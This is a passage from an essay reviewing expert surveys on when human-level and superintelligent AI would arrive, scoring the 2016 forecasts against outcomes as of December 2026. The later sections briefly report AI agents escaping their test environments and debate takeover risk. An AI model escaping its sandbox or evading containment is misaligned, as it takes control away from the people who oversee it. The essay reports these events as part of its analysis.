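- 29 of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI (29%)

The median answers of all 170 respondents were 2022 for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The averages were much later, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few people chose distant ones. The median respondent gave a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that HLMI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity in the long run. The most-cited authors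 put that chance lower, at 21%, including 8% for an existential catastrophe.

Newspapers and think tanks soon cited these results. In December 2014, Muehlhauser wrote for the World Economic Forum that AI scientists "strongly expect" HLMI this century but find the date very hard to predict.

The survey's weak point was that its respondents selected themselves. People who think HLMI is a confused idea may not have bothered to predict when it will come. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". The invitation also said that the results would appear in Bostrom's book, whose subtitle includes the word "dangers". To check for bias, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 people who had not replied, from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors, and urged them by email to respond. Only three did.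 Two of them were from the most-cited group and expected HLMI earlier than that group's original respondents had, which is mildly reassuring, but three replies are too few to show whether the survey was biased.

AGI enthusiasts supplied 42% of the replies, but this distorted the results less than one might expect. The AGI group's median year for a 50% chance was 2040, and the most-cited authors' was 2050. For a 90% chance, the two groups' medians were only five years apart. A bigger problem is that 71 of the 100 most-cited authors did not reply, because their answers could have moved that group's median by decades in either direction.

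### Etzioni's question and his conclusion

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are researchers with a long record of important work. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) replied. Walsh (2017) notes in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that the respondents included Geoffrey Hinton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Google's Peter Norvig.

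The survey had one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, including his examples of scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Nobody answered "in the next 10 years". Six Fellows (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, under a headline that said the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of respondents saw superintelligence as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He also printed some of their comments, which BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeats. One Fellow expected superintelligence to take centuries, "but not never". Another called Bostrom a "professional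 scare monger" and likened him to Donald Trump.

In interviews Etzioni was more moderate than his headline. *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016) quotes him as saying that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 to 100 years. In October he discussed the eventual need for "guardian" programs to stop other AI programs from becoming dangerous, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. So Etzioni accepted that there might be a problem one day, and his actual claims were about timelines and priorities. A survey about dates is relevant to both.

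### The reply from Dafoe and Russell

One of the 54 Fellows who chose "more than 25 years" was Stuart Russell, who had said publicly that he was worried about superintelligence. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, answered Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked only about a date, not about a threat, and had then treated every late date as a lack of concern. Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome.

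Dafoe and Russell also argued that Etzioni had attacked a position Bostrom did not hold. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine could do enormous damage and that preparing for one would take a long time. He wrote in *Superintelligence* that his argument did not depend on a big breakthrough being close, and he thought the experts' median dates were, if anything, too early. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because the worst effects are more than 25 years away.

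This reply succeeds against the headline, as Russell's own answer shows. The question also didn't measure how unsure people were. A Fellow who thought there was a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still naturally answer "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" with "more than 25 years". All 54 Fellows who gave that answer could have held this view, and the results would have been the same. Yet a 30% chance of something so dangerous within a working lifetime would be a good reason for concern.

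Dafoe and Russell were also right that the two surveys are consistent. The most-cited authors' median year for an even chance of HLMI was 2050, which is later than Etzioni's cutoff of 2041, and Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which is more advanced than HLMI. Anyone who gave that estimate would have chosen "more than 25 years".

Some of their other points are weaker. They wrote that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have said that 75% of experts think superintelligence is "inevitable", but people can expect something without thinking it is inevitable. The finding about bad outcomes comes from only 29 people. Their historical example was Lord Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that an eminent scientist can be badly wrong about the near future, but not how often that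 happens.

A late date also somewhat weakens the case for urgency. If Etzioni had written that most senior researchers thought there was plenty of time, his data would have supported him fairly well. In his response of 2 November 2016, he apologised for printing the comparison with Trump and said he had already apologised to Bostrom. He defended the use of data and agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not explain how a date could show that researchers saw no threat. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

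### Walsh's comparison of experts with the public

Toby Walsh, the Australian professor who had predicted in 2015 that threatening AI was 30 or 40 years away, thought both surveys were flawed. In his view, Müller and Bostrom had heard from too many AGI enthusiasts, and Etzioni's question was ambiguous and offered only four answers. In January and February 2017, Walsh put Müller and Bostrom's question about HLMI to 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. He also invited readers of an article on the news site The Conversation to answer, and 548 did.

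| Group | Replies | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: all respondents | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI conferences | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Müller and Bostrom: most-cited authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Walsh: AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh: robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Walsh: readers | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

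The experts' dates for a 50% chance were more than twenty years later than the readers'. The figures in the last column are less exact than they look because Walsh's form offered a few fixed years up to 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never". A median of 2109 or 2118 therefore depends on an assumption about how far "after 2100" extends.

Walsh also asked which of 70 occupations were likely to be at risk of automation within two decades. The AI experts named 31 on average, the robotics experts 29 and the readers between 36 and 37. People who expected HLMI later tended to name fewer occupations. Walsh concluded that society might have more time to adapt than the public feared, and that researchers should dampen public expectations to avoid another "winter", a period when disappointment leads to funding cuts.

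His readers were not a fair sample of the public, though, because they had just read about a program beating top poker players and had chosen to take part. The experts are also hard to compare with those of 2012 and 2013. The later dates may reflect a shift in opinion or just the different people who answered.

### How the dates look in December 2026

Etzioni's ten-year window closed in March 2026 without superintelligence, so all 80 Fellows were right not to choose that answer. This was a success for the sceptics, since it was not obvious after AlphaGo's victory that superintelligence would not arrive in the next decade. The other answers can't be judged yet. If superintelligence arrives by March 2041, the six Fellows who chose 10 to 25 years will be right and the 54 who chose more than 25 years will be wrong. The 20 who chose "never" will be wrong if it ever arrives, but no length of waiting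 can prove them right.

Recent forecasts favour the six much more than seemed likely in 2016. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had earlier put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI should match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. If he is right, 74 of Etzioni's 80 respondents will have been wrong. The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Full automation differs from superintelligence, but if the two arrive at about the same time, even Erdil's forecast implies a roughly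 50% chance of superintelligence by the 2041 cutoff.

Others expect the decisive events sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that an AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". According to his summary, Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on preference learning, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want the leading labs to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up.

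These forecasts may prove as wrong as the old ones, and Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. But the forecasts still undermine the phrase "beyond the foreseeable horizon", because ten years into Etzioni's 25, informed people are arguing about whether superintelligence is one year away or fourteen.

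The HLMI forecasts are hard to score because "most human professions" is ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom admitted that they should have said whether it meant most of the professions that exist or the ones that most people work in. Robots still lag far behind on physical work, so at least the second version looks unmet. The earlier respondents saw a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022 or 2024, so its apparent absence in those years is much what they expected. The forecast by Walsh's experts is more likely to look wrong, because they gave HLMI less than a 10% chance by 2030. If Patel is right, something happened that they thought very unlikely. The readers whose expectations Walsh wanted to dampen gave a median date of 2039, a year before Erdil's date for full automation.

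### Etzioni's canaries

In February 2020 Etzioni returned to MIT Technology Review with a more useful contribution, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". He proposed a list of early warnings, which he called canaries after the birds that miners once used to detect gas. Until the canaries began to die, he wrote, Ng was "entirely correct" about Mars. A critic reprinted the whole article with comments in *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The list had four items:

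1. **Formulating learning problems.** People decide what they need to learn, set targets, collect examples and use feedback. Etzioni wrote that machines did none of this and handled only the "last mile" of learning.
2. **Self-driving cars.** Only driving at a human level would count, including in unusual situations such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street.
3. **AI doctors.** A program would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors, as well as read scans.
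4. **Limited versions of the Turing test.** In the full test, a judge cannot tell a machine from a person in conversation. Etzioni would take a substantive dialogue with a voice assistant on a rich topic as a warning.

Etzioni's fourth "canary", or warning sign of advanced AI, has appeared. He had asked Amazon's assistant Alexa what to do about a trophy that was too large for his carry-on bag, and it could not answer. Research programs had already solved the Winograd puzzles, which test the same ability, so he had tested a product that lagged behind the research. Less than three years later, anyone could discuss a rich topic with ChatGPT.

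The first of Etzioni's warning signs has at least nearly appeared. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research, which is hard to do without deciding what to try next, although people still set the overall agenda. The other two signs are harder to judge. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within limited areas, so they don't yet drive everywhere a person can. Chatbots can interview a patient and discuss complications, but no program does a doctor's whole job.

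Etzioni's list was an improvement on his survey because it named things people could check. The problem is his claim that once a canary collapsed, people would have "ample time" to design robust off-switches and decide which red lines AI must not cross. His critic replied that an AI able to do a doctor's job would already be close to human level, so the warning would come late, and that safety would need much more than an off-switch.

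*New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested in Etzioni's favor that companies would have to solve smaller versions of the safety problem before they could put driverless cars and AI doctors into wide use, although those solutions might not work for more powerful systems. But chatbots came first, and because their mistakes are seldom deadly, companies could release them to the public with much less assurance of safety. If Patel's date of 2030 is right, machines will match the best experts about eight years after the first dead canary. Four of those years have passed, and AI agents were still escaping from their test environments this summer. Mowshowitz writes that he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it in 2027.

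### His views since then

Etzioni was not impressed by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In a conversation published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, he called the excitement "déjà vu all over again". When a program called the Logic Theorist proved theorems from a famous work of mathematical logic in the 1950s, people thought human-level AI was close. He had seen the same enthusiasm for other methods since his student days. His caution was sensible because every earlier wave had disappointed. But each wave used a different method, so those failures could not show how far a language model would get with more data and computing power. GPT-3's successors went much further than the Logic Theorist's did.

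In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, Etzioni (2026) agreed with Gates that AI was already displacing workers, starting with the young, and eroding the taxes that pay for the safety net. Three months earlier, Ng had called stories of mass unemployment irresponsible, so the two sceptics now disagree even about jobs.

In October Etzioni debated Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has warned for years that AI could be catastrophic. Etzioni (2026) writes in *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark* that they disagreed about whether the escape of OpenAI's agents in July was due to rogue AI or human error. Human error fits Etzioni's old comparison with a calculator, but that explanation does not remove the danger, because people will go on making errors with more capable systems. The two men agreed that AI companies cannot regulate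 themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

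## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, scored after ten years

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) replied, a larger and generally less senior group than the 80 scientists Etzioni polled. They answered in years and percentages, so their forecasts can be scored. The ten-year forecasts came due in the early summer of 2026.

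### What the researchers expected

Grace and colleagues tried to avoid the self-selection that weakened Müller and Bostrom's survey by paying respondents, keeping the form to about 12 minutes and not revealing its contents in the invitation. They also compared the public profiles of respondents and non-respondents. Respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,740 against 4,530) and less experience in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). But neither citations nor seniority predicted when a person expected human-level AI, so more replies from senior researchers would probably not have changed the forecast dates much.

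The survey's definition of HLMI was more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's because it covered every task. Respondents were instructed to exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth rising curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2025, after 9 years, and a 50% chance in 2061, after 45 years.

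Some respondents were instead asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their average forecast reached a 50% chance after 122 years, in 2138. This is inconsistent with the 2061 date for tasks, because a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job. The date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 77 years later.

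The forecasts about research are also inconsistent. According to AI Impacts, the median respondent gave an even chance of HLMI within 40 years, but an even chance of automating the job of AI researcher within 50. HLMI would include AI research, so it could not come first. The median for proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals was also 50 years.

Respondents disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion was likely. Grace and colleagues described an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress could speed up more than tenfold within five years. Half the respondents gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, and the rest thought it unlikely. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence,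 and a 50% chance within thirty years.

### How the wording changed the answers

Half the respondents named the number of years until an event had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the chance that the event would happen within each. If people had settled beliefs, both ways of asking would produce the same forecast.

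The survey's two ways of asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) produced different forecasts. Respondents who named years gave a median date 40 years away for a 50% chance of HLMI. Those who gave percentages gave a median chance of 30% that HLMI would arrive within 40 years. Both figures refer to 40 years only because a typing error changed 50 to 40 in the percentage question.

Asking about jobs made a much larger difference. Some respondents answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before being asked about all jobs. They gave a median chance of 0.01% that machines could do every job within 20 years, compared with 10% among people who were simply asked about every task.

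The survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and the wording of the question affected those forecasts too. People asked for the year when AI would have an even chance of doing a task gave a median date within ten years for 28 of the 32 tasks, while people asked for the percentage chance within ten years gave a median of at least 50% for only 16. For example, people who named years gave AI an even chance of composing a song good enough for the US Top 40 within ten years, but people who gave percentages put the chance at 27.5%.

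The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares this to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported "gays" serving in the military than supported "homosexuals" doing so. He suspects many researchers had never considered the question in these terms and made up an answer on the spot. That is probably true of some, but 39% of respondents said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

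Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years (by 2046), while those with degrees from North America gave it the same chance within 74 years (by 2090). Many of the Asian graduates had since moved elsewhere, and all the respondents published at the same two conferences, so differences in their knowledge of machine learning are unlikely to explain the 44-year gap. Yet AI Impacts reports that more than half of respondents guessed they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about the date.

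### Levermore's score in 2023

The 32 tasks are a better test of the respondents' judgement than HLMI, because many of the predicted dates have passed. Levermore (2023) checked the task forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*.

The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore reasoned that if someone had publicly done a task by February 2023, it had been feasible a year earlier. He therefore compared what AI had done by February 2023 with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He used the median answers of respondents who had given a number of years for each probability on the form, and rounded each forecast down to the nearest of those probabilities. For example, if the median respondent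 gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, Levermore counted the forecast as 10%.

Levermore judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and estimated that the respondents had expected about 9. He admitted that some of his verdicts were debatable and thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

In a revised version of the post, Levermore (2023) gives the respondents a Brier score of 0.21. The score can be reproduced from the rounded forecasts, which were 90% for one task, 50% for seven and 10% for the other 24. AI had done the 90% task, winning at poker, which adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total. Each of the seven forecasts at 50% adds 0.25 whatever the outcome. Of the 24 tasks at 10%, the six that AI had done add 0.81 each, and the 18 it had not done add 0.01 each. The total is 6.80, and dividing it by the 32 tasks gives about 0.21.

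The original version gave a score of 0.19. After readers objected, Levermore reclassified beating the best players at the video game StarCraft 2 as not done and explaining a program's moves in a game as done, so the number of completed tasks stayed at ten. The forecast for StarCraft was 50%, so that change did not affect the score. The forecast for explaining moves was 10%, so its penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which added 0.025 to the average across 32 tasks.

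Reversing another disputed verdict would have had the same effect. Levermore thought that no program had yet written a high-school history essay that would earn a high mark. If he had counted that as done, the score would have been 0.24, close to the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to every question. The second decimal place therefore depends on one or two judgement calls.

Levermore also calculated what would have happened if the respondents had been more or less optimistic about every task:

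| Change to every forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

Any of these shifts would have made the forecasts less accurate, so as of early 2023 the researchers had judged the overall pace of progress about right. This is a success for a group that included many sceptics of near-term human-level AI.

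The respondents were much less successful at predicting which tasks AI would do first. Someone who knew in advance only that AI would do 10 of the 32 tasks, and so gave each one a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The comparison is slightly unfair to the respondents, because nobody knew the total in 2016 and Levermore estimates that his shortcuts made their score 5–10% worse than it should be. But it suggests that their opinions about particular tasks added little. Levermore concluded that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the respondents expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

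The clearest miss was the forecast for Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that AI could beat the best human players within six years, but nobody had shown a program that could. Levermore thought the main reason was that no laboratory had seriously tried. If so, the task may well have been feasible, and the respondents' mistake was to overestimate laboratories' interest in it.

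### The 32 tasks in December 2026

Alexander scored the same tasks in 2023 and disagreed with Levermore only about the history essay, which Alexander counted as done that year. The two had compared notes, so their verdicts are not independent. The table below starts from their verdicts and adds later results. The numbers are median forecasts, in years from 2016, from respondents who named years. "Open" means that both men judged the task undone in early 2023, though it may be feasible now.

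| Task | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Verdict | What AI has done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language and code** | | | | |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 5 | 10 | Done | ChatGPT, 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 10 | 15 | Done | ChatGPT, 2022 |
| Give good answers where no answer is certain | 10 | 17.5 | Done | ChatGPT, 2022 |
| Write a high-scoring school history essay | 7 | 15 | Done | Chatbots, 2023 |
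| Write simple, readable Python code from examples | 10 | 20 | Done, disputed | OpenAI's Codex, 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise like a typical person | 10 | 20 | Done, disputed | OpenAI's Whisper, 2022 |
| Translate like a fluent amateur | 7 | 15 | Probably done | Language models, after 2023 |
| Provide telephone banking like a human operator | 6 | 10 | Open | |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 10 | 15 | Open | |
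| Learn to translate speech from film subtitles | 10 | 15 | Open | |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one document | 20 | 50 | Open | |
| **Images** | | | | |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 4.5 | 6.5 | Done | Achieved by 2021 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 10 | 20 | Done | Achieved by 2021 |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture | 8 | 20 | Open | |
| **Mathematics and science** | | | | |
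| Match the best students in the Putnam competition | 35 | 55 | Done | AxiomProver, 2025 |
| Routinely think of and prove theorems for top journals | 50 | 90 | Partly done | OpenAI's agents and Claude, 2026 |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 5 | 10 | Done, disputed | Achieved by 2022 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 10 | 20 | Open | |
| **Games** | | | | |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 5.5 | Done | Pluribus, 2019 |
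| Explain a program's moves to a layman | 10 | 15 | Done, disputed | ChatGPT, 2022 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 15 | Disputed | DeepMind's Agent57, 2020 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video | 5 | 10 | Disputed | DeepMind's AlphaStar, 2019 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 4 | 6 | Open | |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 5 | 10 | Open | |
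| Beat the best Go players with a human amount of practice | 8.5 | 19.5 | Open | |
| Match a novice at a random game within ten minutes | 10 | 15 | Open | |
| **Physical tasks** | | | | |
| Fold laundry as well and fast as a shop worker | 5.5 | 10 | Open | |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 | 15 | Open | |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 10 | 20 | Open | |
| **Songs and fiction** | | | | |
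| Compose a US Top 40 song | 10 | 20 | Open | |
| Imitate a particular singer's new song perfectly | 10 | 20 | Open | |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 | 50 | Open | |

Twelve of the 32 tasks are done, although four of those verdicts could be disputed. Another four are probably, partly or arguably done, and the remaining 16 are open.

The present count of 12 to 16 tasks fits what half of the researchers expected and falls short of what the other half expected, though every open task that turns out to be feasible will raise it. The first half gave each task a percentage chance within ten years, and their median answers add up to an expected total of about 13 tasks. The other half, who named years, expected faster progress. They gave nine tasks at least a 90% chance by 2026 and another 19 at least a 50% chance, which implies a total of about 18.

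Under Levermore's rule, the ten-year forecasts also cannot be called failures until the middle of 2027. If a laboratory starts building a laundry robot in June 2026 and succeeds in May 2027, folding laundry was feasible within ten years of the survey.

Most of the disputes are about how strictly to read the question. Codex could write a sorting program, but it had probably seen many such programs in training. The question described a system that had only a specification and a few examples. Levermore counted the task as done because he thought this restriction applied to what the system received when someone used it, not to its training. For sorting long lists, he relied on a program that was faster than standard methods on up to a billion numbers. A colleague at first thought the program did not learn in the way the question required, but later deferred to him.

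Explaining moves is a more doubtful case. The question required an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", and ChatGPT can give a plausible reason for another program's chess move. That reason can satisfy a layman without being the real one, so the verdict depends on whether a convincing but false explanation counts.

In StarCraft, AlphaStar beat 99.8% of human players but not reliably the very best, and it didn't have to read the game from a video of the screen. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts the Atari task as achieved because Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark in March 2020. Levermore and Alexander still listed it as undone three years later. Zhang and colleagues also report that Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top players at Texas hold 'em in 2019. Pluribus did not enter the World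 Series of Poker, but the survey question only required it to play well enough to win.

The nine forecasts at 90% are the best test of overconfidence. If the respondents were well calibrated, about eight of those tasks should be feasible by now. Four are done: answering factual questions, sorting objects, sorting lists and playing poker. StarCraft is in dispute, and Angry Birds, Atari after 20 minutes' practice, telephone banking and folding laundry are open. If all five of these were still infeasible in 2026, 44% of the tasks given a 90% chance would have become feasible. However, three of the five are video games that interested researchers much less once language models took off, so the lack of success on them is weaker evidence than usual that AI can't do them.

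That excuse works less well for physical tasks, because many companies want robots that can handle household objects. The median respondent in 2016 expected an even chance that by late 2021 a robot could fold laundry as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. In early 2023, Levermore and Alexander found none that was good enough. The LEGO task required a robot with ordinary hardware to assemble any set. In the race, a two-legged robot had to beat the fastest human runners through city streets. By 2022, according to Alexander, researchers had moved their even-chance dates to 2027 for laundry and LEGO and 2032 for the race.

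### Mathematics came decades early

The largest errors on the other side were in mathematics. The Putnam competition is a six-hour exam of 12 very hard problems for North American undergraduates. Respondents who named years in 2016 gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best students by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. Respondents who gave percentages put the chance within ten years at 5%.

AI did it in nine and a half years. On 6 December 2025, the company Axiom received the problems from an official supervisor as students began each part of the exam. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes how its program AxiomProver solved eight problems within the exam time, and Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* records that it solved the other four in the following days. The program wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Its proof for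 the first problem took 110 minutes and was 652 lines long.

The best of the 4,335 students scored 110 out of 120, and the median was 2, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). AxiomProver's eight solutions when time ran out would be worth 80 points if perfect, which put it behind the best student, but a few days later it was ahead of everyone. The 2016 question had no time limit, so "done" is a fair verdict, though a stricter judge could ask for another year's exam.

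A second program did similarly well on older Putnam exams. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that its system solved 637 of 672 past problems with one attempt at each. Solutions to past problems are easy to find online and may have been in the program's training material, so the fresh exam is better evidence.

The harder task was to "routinely and autonomously" devise and prove theorems good enough for the top journals. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of doing this by 2066. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In November a mathematician working with Claude proved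 the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem.

These successes were part of a wave of AI results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months during that wave, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

AI can therefore now prove important theorems, about forty years before the date by which the researchers gave it an even chance. The task also required AI to think of the theorems, and it has less clearly done that, because people had posed the famous problems long before. The Putnam forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.90. The median respondent gave the whole theorem task a 5% chance within ten years, and that forecast also gets a penalty of 0.90 if the task counts as done, but almost none if it doesn't.

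The researchers also got the order wrong. In 2016 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel before it could do either mathematical task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers still expected this order in 2023, with the bestseller coming 20 years before AI could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem.

The forecasts for AI research have not failed yet, but they look weak. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 0% chance that machines could take over the whole job of AI researcher within ten years, which was correct, and only a 1% chance within 20 years. Ten of those years remain, and Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's measured model research and development.

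### Did researchers change their minds in time?

Other surveys repeated the HLMI question after 2016:

| Survey | People in the survey or forecasting sample | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of automating all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019, new respondents | 296 | | 2060 | |
| 2019, people from the 2016 survey | 49 | | 2076 | |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
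| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers changed their main forecast after new capabilities appeared. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which they gave HLMI an even chance of arriving moved by one year, although researchers had meanwhile built GPT-3 and programs that could write code. Then ChatGPT came out, and by October 2023 the date was 13 years earlier. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues had also invited authors from four more venues in 2023, but these gave much the same answers as those from the original two, so the new sample does not explain the change.

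The 2019 survey is harder to compare because Zhang and colleagues gave new respondents an easier definition, under which machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Machines should meet an easier definition sooner, but the forecast date hardly changed. The people who had also answered in 2016 got the original definition, and their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. With only 49 people, this could be chance, but the results show no sign that three years of progress had made them expect HLMI sooner.

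Mathematics is an exception. By 2019 researchers had brought the Putnam date forward by 29 years and the date for publishable theorems by 12 years. By 2022 their median date for the Putnam was 2027, only about a year after AxiomProver's success. Between 2016 and 2019 they also moved the date for a bestselling novel from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues think advances in language models may explain that change.

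The 2022 respondents, however, were poor at forecasting progress on everyday language tasks. Between June and August, they predicted that AI would need four to ten years to accomplish five of these tasks. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November and, by Alexander's account, could do all five straight away.

Respondents in 2022 even gave future dates for some things AI had already done. Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Some respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something that had already happened, but that can't explain the errors about ChatGPT, which did not exist when they answered.

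Alexander suggests that people were choosing a number of years that sounded sensible rather than estimating a date. Whenever they were asked, they would say that a moderately hard task was five to ten years away. In 2016 that habit produced dates in the early 2020s, which looked accurate, but in 2022 it produced dates around 2030, which looked foolish. His evidence is that the typical date for the 32 tasks moved three years later over the six years between the surveys. It would not have moved if researchers had kept to their original dates, and it would have moved six years if they had always given the same number of years. The actual shift was halfway between, so the good score in 2023 was probably part knowledge and part luck.

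Answers in 2023 also still depended on how the question was worded. People asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while the figure was 34 years for people asked for percentages. Respondents still expected the automation of all jobs about 70 years later than machines that could do all tasks. The regional gap had narrowed, with Asian graduates expecting HLMI 11 years before everyone else.

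Newer panels expect faster progress but are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Their median forecasts of 2025 results on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. But three-quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI above 10%, so they were probably more worried about AI than researchers in general.

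Other experts continued to expect too little of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) had underestimated progress on three standard tests of AI, including one in mathematics. OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts had given AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter had given it only 30%.

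## Yann LeCun on timelines and machine self-preservation

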